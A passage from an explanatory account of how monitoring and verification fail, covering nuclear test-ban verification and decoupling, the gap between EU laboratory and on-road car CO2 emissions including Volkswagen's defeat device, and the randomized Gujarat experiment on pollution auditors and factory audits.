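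A country can also make an explosion look smaller by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique seismologists call decoupling. The pressure spreads out before it reaches the cavity walls, so the seismic waves are weaker than they would be if rock were packed tightly around the bomb. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that decoupling in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A signal that looks like 10 tons could come from an ordinary 10-ton explosion or from a muffled one of 200 to 400 tons. Inspectors can't correct for this deliberate bias without knowing about the cavity. Decoupling is also risky for the tester, who can't be sure beforehand how well the muffling will work.

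### The 2019 charge against Russia

In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. When a reporter asked whether Russia had carried out such tests, he would say only that it had the "capability". Two weeks later his agency said that Russia had "conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield". Russia's foreign minister called the accusation "a crude provocation", and his deputy said that Russia was fully complying with the treaty.

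Ashley also said that Russia had not affirmed the zero-yield standard, which was incorrect. The same deputy minister had co-written a 2017 article saying that the treaty bans nuclear explosions "whatever the yield", and Ashley admitted that he did not know of the article.

The factual claim is harder to judge because the evidence is secret. Kimball, who heads an association that campaigns for the treaty, suspected that new officials had reinterpreted old intelligence. As late as December 2015, a senior US official had told Congress that only North Korea had conducted tests with a nuclear yield in this century. The State Department repeated the charge against Russia in 2020, but it referred only to "some" activities since 1996 and kept the evidence classified. The charge could still be true. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues speculate that satellites may have photographed containment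 vessels on their way into Russian tunnels. They also suggest that Russia might have run supercritical tests because these produce far more radiation than subcritical ones and are therefore easier to measure, whereas the United States is spending about $2 billion on equipment for its subcritical experiments.

If Russia did conduct such tests, it may have gained little from them, though even a test with no military value would violate a limit of zero. The National Academy of Sciences found no significant advantage in tests below one ton. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also doubted that very low-yield tests would matter militarily.

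### The 2026 charge against China

The charge against China involved larger explosions. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. He also said China had been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. According to the National Academy of Sciences, tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve its weapon designs.

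The CTBTO replied the same day that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details including a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of about 2.75. In a second statement that day, CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that time. Both were far below 500 tons, so "with this data alone, it is not possible to assess the cause".

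The two statements are compatible. The first doesn't show that no test took place, because the network can't rule out a test that small. The coordinates in the second put the two events about 60 kilometers apart, though signals this weak are hard to locate.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, independently found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. Its P waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern, but an earthquake can show it too, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its seismologist Ben Dando told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" (Connecticut Public, 2026). *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute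 CSIS, found that satellite images did not help settle the question either.

The public evidence therefore shows that something shook the ground and that it may have been an explosion, but not that any explosion was nuclear. Decoupling makes the claim hard to test, because a well-muffled explosion and a small natural tremor would both leave a faint signal. The US government may have other, unpublished intelligence.

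China called the accusation "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. By the end of September, the US Energy Department was saying it had determined that China carried out the test, according to KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since it began a voluntary moratorium in 1992. On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, he said Russia and China were testing without admitting it and he did not want the United States to be the only country not testing. DiNanno mentioned the order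 in his Geneva speech just before accusing China.

The order's meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missiles. The words "on an equal basis" also tie American testing to what other countries do, which is disputed. Matching the tests Russia is accused of might mean explosions smaller than a stick of dynamite, while matching China's alleged preparations would mean yields of hundreds of tons. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would help them catch up with American knowledge.

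On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026) described the experiment as non-nuclear and said it would improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. In November, Trump met the Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

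### Inspections that depend on nine ratifications

The treaty provides a way to investigate such accusations. Any party may request a short-notice inspection of the place where it suspects a nuclear explosion. But inspectors can go only once the treaty is in force, and for that all 44 states listed in one of its annexes must ratify it. Although 178 states have ratified the treaty, nine of the 44 have not:

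- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The United States and the two countries it accuses, Russia and China, are all on this list. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and de Troullioud de Lanversin and his colleagues think China is probably waiting for the United States to ratify first. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a similar problem, because it postponed the exchange of calibration data until ratification.

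Inspections might not settle every case even then. An explosion of hundreds of tons would probably leave more for inspectors to find than a hydronuclear test in a sealed vessel, which the host can bury. Inspections also need to happen quickly, but the United States publicly accused China more than five years after the alleged test.

### Voluntary openness at test sites

In 2002 a Russian presidential adviser suggested that, once the treaty was in force, states could exchange geological data and install extra sensors at test sites. Countries could also invite observers without waiting for the treaty to take effect. After the 2019 accusation, Kimball proposed that American and Russian experts visit each other's sites.

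The United States made its own offer in June 2023. Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said it was willing to host international observers at its subcritical experiments. She also proposed that countries observe each other's experiments with radiation detectors. By mid-October neither Russia nor China had responded, and the United States had not sent them a formal written proposal.

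De Troullioud de Lanversin and his colleagues suggest that inspectors examine the steel vessels after the experiments. Fission leaves radioactive products in a vessel, and its neutrons make the steel radioactive. Inspectors could measure the resulting gamma rays months or years later to estimate how much fission took place. A supercritical test usually produces many times more fission than a subcritical one, so even a rough estimate could tell the two apart. The host would have to leave the vessels unburied, let inspectors tag them and allow monitoring of the tunnel entrances, so that nobody could swap a vessel or bring one in secretly. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) explores a way to estimate very low yields from these gamma-ray measurements.

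Another approach would keep the instruments away from the weapon material. Fission produces neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) proposes placing a detector near a chemical explosion or subcritical experiment, but physically separate from it, to set an upper limit on how much fission could have occurred. The detector has to be close because the neutrino signal falls with the square of the distance. It could therefore support a country's claim about an announced experiment but would be of little use in searching for a secret one.

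## European car makers' voluntary emissions target and the laboratory test

Cars are much easier to inspect than nuclear test sites, because anyone can rent one and measure how much fuel it burns. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members would cut their new cars' average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008. They missed the target, and the European Union (EU) replaced the promise with a binding law in 2009. Both the promise and the law relied on a laboratory test whose results drifted further and further from what cars emitted on the road.

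### A promise with a threat behind it

According to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the 140-gram target applied to the average of all new cars that ACEA's members sold in the EU, as measured in the official laboratory test. The average was supposed to reach 165 to 170 grams by 2003. No company had its own target, so one that did little could hope that the others would make up for it.

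ACEA and the Commission jointly monitored progress and wrote yearly reports, such as the European Commission's *Monitoring of ACEA's Commitment on CO2 Emission Reductions from Passenger Cars* (2005). The Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, unless the cause was something for which ACEA could not "be held accountable". Like the "whoops" clause in the nuclear test limit, this exception left room to argue about causes as well as numbers. Japanese and Korean car makers promised to reach 140 grams by 2009, according to the law that replaced the promises (European Union, 2009).

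For 2003, the European Commission (2005) gave two averages for ACEA, 163 grams from governments' data and 161 from ACEA's own. Both beat the interim target, so the difference didn't matter. But the interim target was easy. Equal yearly cuts from about 185 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have brought the average down to 157 in 2003.

In 2004 ACEA's average was 161 grams, according to the European Commission (2006). The European Parliament's *Air pollution* reports that the Commission found the car makers had met their obligations up to that year. But ACEA had taken nine years to cut 24 grams and now had to cut another 21 in four. Just Auto's *EU prods carmakers over CO2* reports that the EU's industry commissioner, Günter Verheugen, called the situation "not satisfactory" and that the Commission warned of a possible law.

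The Commission was slow to publish the average emissions for 2005 and 2006. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) got access to the Commission's database first, using the EU's law on access to documents. ACEA's average was 160 grams in both years, according to T&E's *Progress of the Voluntary Commitment in 2006* (2007). The average car also got heavier, from 1,357 kilograms in 2005 to 1,382 in 2007 (European Commission, 2009).

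The average for all car makers fell from 158.7 grams in 2007 to 153.5 grams in 2008, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). This was the largest yearly drop since monitoring began, and the economic crisis may have contributed to it. ACEA's own average fell by 4.7 grams, far too little to reach 140.

The 2009 law set mandatory targets and penalties for exceeding them. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), Tietge, Díaz and colleagues found that official average emissions fell by about 3% a year after the law, compared with about 1% a year before it. Car makers met the law's 2015 target of 130 grams two years early.

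### How the laboratory produced the official figure

Both the promise and the law used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) test. A car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes and instruments analyzed the exhaust. Because every car followed the same pattern under controlled conditions, laboratories could repeat the test and compare the results.

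The car maker prepared the test vehicle, and it chose and paid the firm that ran or witnessed the test. A national authority then approved the model based on the results. Researchers later studied the effects of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

A car on rollers does not push through the air, so the laboratory has to make the rollers resist the wheels as a road would. It uses a formula of this form:

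resistance = a + b × speed + c × speed²

The first term comes mostly from the tires and the last mostly from the air. The maker finds the three constants, called road load coefficients, by letting a car coast along a track and measuring how quickly it slows down. If all three are 10% too low, the engine does 10% less work than it should at any steady speed in every test of that model. Nobody routinely checked the makers' figures, and Tietge and colleagues cite independent organizations that measured higher coefficients than makers had submitted.

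The rules left room for other ways to lower the result:

- The air conditioning and entertainment systems stayed off.
- The laboratory could be as warm as 30°C, and the battery could start fully charged, which saved the engine work.
- The maker could declare a CO₂ figure up to 4% below the measured one.
- Systems that switch the engine off when the car stops saved more fuel in the test than on the road.

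Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that road load coefficients explain more than a third of the gap between laboratory and road, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory explain more than half. The estimates come from different studies, so they may overlap. The car makers could influence this bias, which made them look better, whereas the bias in the nuclear case came from the geology of Kazakhstan and made the Soviet Union look worse than it was.

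### The gap on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, began comparing official and on-road emissions in 2012. It used fuel consumption as a proxy for CO₂, which works well because nearly all the carbon in the fuel turns into CO₂ when the engine burns it.

The first comparison covered 28,000 cars from Spritmonitor.de, a free German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel purchases. By the sixth update, Tietge and colleagues had data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries from 15 sources, including fuel card companies, company fleets and car magazines. They calculated the gap as the percentage by which on-road emissions exceeded the official figure. It grew from about 8% for new cars in 2001 to 39% in 2017. That year it was 36% for private cars and 42% for company cars, which people tend to drive faster.

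The researchers also estimated average emissions on the road for all new cars in the EU, using only the German website's gap:

| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimate for the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
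| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The official average reached 140 grams in 2010, two years after ACEA's deadline, but the cars sold that year emitted about 169 grams on the road. Over the whole period, the official average fell by 51 grams and the road estimate by only 19. Before 2008, the Commission corrected its yearly averages by 0.7% because the test had changed since the car makers made their promises. That correction was about one gram, while the gap between the official average and the road estimate in 2008 was about 24.

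Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical, but that is unlikely to explain the trend. A German household survey designed to represent the whole population showed similar gaps, and an unusual but stable group of drivers would produce a constant error rather than a growing one. The fall in the official figure makes the same excess a larger percentage, but that doesn't explain the trend either. The 2001 excess of 12 grams would have been 10% of the official average in 2017, but by then the excess was 44 grams. The gap also tended to jump when a maker redesigned a model and had to test it again, which suggests that makers were getting better at the test.

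The law seems to have both reduced real emissions and made the official figures less accurate. From 2001 to 2008, the road estimate fell by about 0.6 grams a year. Over the next nine years, it fell by about 1.7 grams a year, but the gap between the road estimate and the official figure also widened about twice as fast. Penalties gave makers a reason to build more efficient cars and to exploit flexibility in the test. The comparison is rough, because it applies German data to the whole EU and ignores other influences such as the recession.

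The gap stopped growing after 2015. Makers had already met that year's target, and the next one was not due until 2020. Tietge and colleagues also suggest that makers may have used up most of the test's flexibilities or become more careful under greater public scrutiny.

### Meeting the test that the law prescribed

Car makers can answer that they met the test the law prescribed. The 1999 recommendation defined the target by that test, and the 2009 law kept the same test. On the road, emissions also depend on traffic, weather and the driver's habits, which the maker doesn't control. Even ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) said that its analysis was "not intended to incriminate" the makers.

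This defense is about interpretation rather than measurement. It is a good answer to an accusation of breaking the law, but a weaker one to the complaint that emissions barely fell, because the makers supplied some of the figures that made the test lenient. It also doesn't excuse the makers for breaking their original promise, since they missed the 140-gram target even on this favorable test.

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap added about 400 euros a year to the average buyer's fuel bill. Because many governments tax cars according to their official emissions, the gap also reduced tax revenue, by about 10 billion euros across 11 European countries in 2016. Car makers that reported realistic figures had to spend more on technology to meet the same target than rivals that exploited the test.

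### Volkswagen's defeat device

A car maker can't use the same defense if its cars recognize the test and behave differently during it. Software that does this is called a defeat device. When a car is tested on rollers, its steering wheel stays still and its speed follows a published pattern. Volkswagen's software used signals like these to recognize a test, and it fully ran the pollution controls only during tests. The case concerned nitrogen oxides rather than CO₂. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and irritate the lungs.

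ICCT helped to uncover the cheating by accident. It wanted on-road measurements to support its case for stricter European limits on nitrogen oxides, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. It hired a team at West Virginia University. The team drove three diesel cars on set routes with a portable emissions measurement system (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019).

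The portable system is a smaller version of laboratory equipment and runs on a battery pack or a small generator, according to Autocar Professional's *How a university lab helped unearth the VW emissions scandal*. It sits in the car and analyzes the exhaust during normal driving. The team drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that two of the cars were also tested in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

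The project was cheap. News reports put its cost at about $50,000, but the team reported receiving $69,387, after proposing a budget of about $193,662 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxides as the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations* reported that the BMW passed. The test did not need to be very precise to detect excesses this large, since both Volkswagens would have been over the standard even if the instrument had read double the true emissions.

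The university published its findings in May 2014. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted level, and the company had to recall about 482,000 of them, according to the West Virginia Press Association.

With the portable equipment, the maker no longer controlled the test conditions. Researchers could rent a car and measure it without the maker's permission, and the software had no laboratory test to recognize. But the measurements didn't show why the emissions were so high. A faulty part could also have caused high readings, and three cars were too few to show how common the problem was. California's regulator, which had powers that the university lacked, pursued the matter. The EU later added road tests for nitrogen oxides, which became mandatory for most new cars in September 2019.

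### A new laboratory test and fuel meters in cars

For CO₂, the EU began in September 2017 to replace the NEDC laboratory test with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which represents real driving better. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), an ICCT study, compares both tests with German drivers' fuel records for cars registered in 2018. The gap was about 30% with the old test and 8% with the new one. (The ICCT recalculated the older gaps, so these figures don't exactly match the table above.) By 2023 the gap with the new test had grown to about 12%.

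In 2024 ACEA objected that ICCT's data "is not fully representative", according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The objection had some merit, because the data came from a German website used mostly by private drivers. Better data were already on the way, because since 2021 new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a meter that records their total fuel use and distance travelled.

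The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) contained the first official results. Among cars first registered in 2021, gasoline cars emitted 23.7% more CO₂ than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more. The Commission warned that these results were preliminary. They covered only 7.2% of the new cars, mostly from a few makers, and those cars were heavier than average.

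Díaz and colleagues later analyzed meter data from about 8 million cars and weighted them to match sales:

| Year of registration | Gap, combustion cars | Share of combustion cars with data | Gap, plug-in hybrids | Share of plug-in hybrids with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 41% | 265% | 54% |
| 2022 | 18% | 32% | 323% | 38% |
| 2023 | 19% | 13% | 401% | 16% |

The combustion column includes non-plug-in hybrids. Its gap is larger than the 11% to 12% that German drivers recorded in the same years, so ICCT's unrepresentative data probably understated the gap, likely because they left out most company cars. The 2023 figures are less certain because data had come in from fewer cars. Without the weighting, the gap for combustion cars that year would be about 23% rather than 19%.

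A gap of 401% means that plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official figure. These cars can run on a battery or an engine, and the official figure depends on the utility factor, which is the share of distance that drivers are assumed to cover on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometer on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the test assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 0.2 × 150, or 30 grams per kilometer. If the owner covers only 20% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 0.8 × 150, or 120 grams per kilometer, which is four times the official figure.

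The assumed share rises with the car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never plugs the car in. This may partly explain why the gap has grown. Mercedes, which made nearly all the diesel plug-in hybrids, had the largest gap of the major brands in 2023, at 614%.

The error also exaggerates the overall fall in emissions. From 2018 to 2023, the official average for all new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Nearly all of the real reduction came from electric car sales. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16%, while emissions on the road fell by 1%.

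Using fuel meters still requires trusting the makers, who collect the data wirelessly or when a car comes in for service. Owners can refuse to share it. In the first year, most makers supplied usable data for less than 5% of their new cars. EU governments have had to collect data at roadworthiness tests since May 2023, but as of June 2026 the public datasets still contained only the makers' data.

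For CO₂, the lack of a cheap instrument was only part of the problem. Drivers had been logging their fuel use on the German website since 2001, and ICCT published its first comparison in 2012, but the EU introduced a new test only in 2017 and fuel meters only in 2021. By law, laboratory figures rather than meter readings still determine whether a maker has met its target. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess whether, from 2030, it could adjust each maker's results for the gap between laboratory and real-world emissions. Díaz and colleagues argue that there is enough data to start adjusting them in 2027.

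The EU has begun to correct the figures for plug-in hybrids. It lowered the assumed share of electric driving in 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027. These corrections matter to car makers because plug-in hybrids contribute significantly to meeting their targets, according to Öko-Institut (2025), a German research institute. In June 2026 a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending further corrections, according to newmobility.news' *PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). The European Environment Agency (2026) published another year of meter data on 3 September. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* cites new EU data and puts these cars' average emissions at six times the official figure.

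## The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors

European car makers chose and paid the firms that tested their cars, but so many other things distorted the results that nobody could say how much harm this arrangement did. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to isolating that harm. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the state's environmental regulator randomly selected about half of 473 industrial plants and changed who chose and paid their auditors. A second team then measured the same pollution again. Because the selection was random, the change is the most likely cause of any large difference that later appeared between these plants and the rest.

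### Auditors who depended on the plants they measured

Gujarat produces about 19% of India's manufacturing output and has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. Its regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced India's first system of third-party environmental audits to make up for weak official inspections.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the audit system worked. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified audit firm every year. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and sent the readings to the regulator. Each pollutant had a numerical limit, such as 150 milligrams of suspended particles per cubic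 meter of boiler smoke.

The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify any auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

But the plant chose the auditor, agreed the fee and could hire someone else the following year. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing that client, while one with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. This conflict of interest is common. Companies hire the accountants who audit their books, and the researchers knew of no audit market in which anyone but the audited party hired the auditor.

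Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. The gap suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Plant owners sued to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't act on them. In 2009 the regulator asked researchers to help reform the system, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong.

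### Four changes and a second measurement

The 473 plants were in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The old system continued at 240 of them. The other 233 came under new rules:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
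- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places and came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor. The researchers call these repeat measurements backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

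Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, which showed how accurate ordinary audits were. The auditors of those plants didn't know how likely a backcheck was, and the results did not affect their pay. About six months after the last audits, a survey measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The backchecks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

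The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the backchecks did not. If plants had been saving money by cleaning up just enough to pass, or if the government had chosen a limit that most plants already met, the backchecks would have bunched there too. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who invents a reading doesn't need to find out how clean a plant is, and a number slightly below the limit passes without attracting attention.

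The pattern held across the eight pollutants in the study. About 56% of backchecks were within the limit, but auditors reported compliance for 84% of the same readings. The difference of 29 percentage points is the rate of false compliance reports. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest audit and a backcheck ten days later will sometimes disagree, but random error can't explain such a large difference in one direction.

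### What the new rules changed

The table shows the effects of the reform. The last column gives the 95% range, calculated from the published standard errors. To combine different pollutants, the researchers expressed pollution levels in standard deviations, which measure how widely readings of each pollutant vary.

| Outcome | Under the old system | Effect of the reform | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
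| False reports of compliance | 29% of readings | −23 points | −31 to −16 |
| Extra readings just under the limit, compared with backchecks | 27 points | −19 points | −25 to −12 |
| Auditors' readings minus backchecks | −0.30 standard deviations | +0.21 | +0.07 to +0.35 |
| Actual pollution, all pollutants | – | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Actual water pollution | – | −0.30 standard deviations | −0.61 to +0.01 |
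| Actual air pollution | – | −0.05 standard deviations | −0.16 to +0.06 |
| Plants' readings truly within the limit | 57% | +3 points | −3 to +8 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and by more than half even at the low end of the estimated range. Some auditors were still dishonest under the new rules. Audits placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, while backchecks placed 14% there.

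The evidence suggests that the new system changed how auditors reported, rather than just attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Comparing each firm with itself, the researchers found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. A stricter version of this comparison, which also uses the backchecks, finds an effect in the same direction but is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

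The evidence that plants polluted less is weaker. It comes from only about half the plants, because the rest were also part of a second experiment. Much of the difference also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, and the range around that estimate almost reached zero. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

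Pollution fell mostly at the dirtiest plants, and few plants moved from violation to compliance. The regulator's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at serious risk of these penalties but gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to change.

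Many plants also started far from compliance. One measure of water pollution is the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste. The limit was 30 milligrams per liter, but plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, leaving their average at roughly five times the limit.

Plants could also avoid an honest audit by not filing a report. In a typical year, about three in ten filed none, under both systems. The estimated fall in pollution was smaller among plants that did file, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system chose not to file. Correcting for differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't barely changed the main results on false reporting.

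Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study, the regulator responded to the findings by changing its rules to make audits independent.

### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

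The researchers also doubt that any of the changes would work alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee, or share it with the plant, and still invent readings. Backchecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still win clients. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

The effect of pay for accuracy can be partly separated from that of the other three changes, because it began a year later. Auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution from the start, so the first three changes had some effect without it. The levels they reported fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began (95% range 0.08 to 0.44), while levels reported under the old system did not jump.

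This suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped, but its timing was not randomized, so anything else that changed only for the reform plants at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. The researchers attribute the downward drift to falling pollution, but auditors gradually becoming more lenient would have produced the same trend in their reports.

Tentative evidence suggests that backchecks mattered too. After the colleges backchecked one of the plants an audit firm covered under the old system, the firm's later reports on old-system plants became more accurate, presumably because it realized that someone might check again. The results are also evidence against the idea that auditors became more honest because they had more money. A firm with more money could have afforded to measure properly at every plant it audited, but the same firms reported differently depending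 on which rules a plant was under.

### More inspections, chosen at random

The second experiment tested whether the regulator could get the same result by sending its own inspectors more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at half the plants in their sample and required the regulator to allocate the extra visits randomly (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The sample of 960 plants included all 473 from the audit study (*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, 2018).

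The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. In one comparison in the supplement, the share of readings within the limit rose about 2.5 percentage points from about 60% (95% range roughly −2 to +7 points). The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were receiving extra visits, so they probably did not treat those plants more gently.

The researchers think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The regulator normally targeted plants it suspected of polluting heavily. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits were random and found fewer extreme violators. Because the regulator in effect reserved its harshest penalties for pollution several times the legal limit, another visit to a plant below that level changed little.

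In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate depends on a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, so it is less certain than the direct finding that extra random inspections achieved little.

Random selection worked well in the audit study because plants could no longer pick a lenient auditor. It worked badly in the inspection study because it kept the regulator from using what it knew to decide where to send the extra inspectors. Even so, the researchers concluded that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could provide some of that information.

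### Factory audits for global brands

Clothing brands and other large buyers also rely on auditors, who check working conditions in suppliers' factories against a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what influences these auditors' findings. According to the researchers' 2021 summary, they analyzed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit rather than the buyer. They also reported fewer when the team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men.

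The finding about payment fits the Gujarat result and extends it to many more countries and industries. It is weaker evidence of cause because nobody randomly assigned who would pay, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways from those whose buyers pay. A team may also find fewer violations on its second visit because the factory fixed the problems found on the first. Without an independent repeat of each audit, a short list of violations can mean either a good factory or a lenient auditor. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* likewise says that researchers generally cannot observe whether auditors tell the truth.

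The results on experience and training also show that money isn't the only influence. An auditor with no financial reason to please the factory may still miss a violation because he doesn't know where to look. The Gujarat reform didn't directly address auditors' skill, although paying them for accuracy gave them a reason to improve.

The audit of the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, was a notorious failure. On 11 September 2012 a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of whom could not escape because exits were locked and windows barred. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local subcontractor had done the inspection for RINA. In 2020 a Pakistani court found that arsonists had started the fire, but the arson does not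 explain why workers could not get out.

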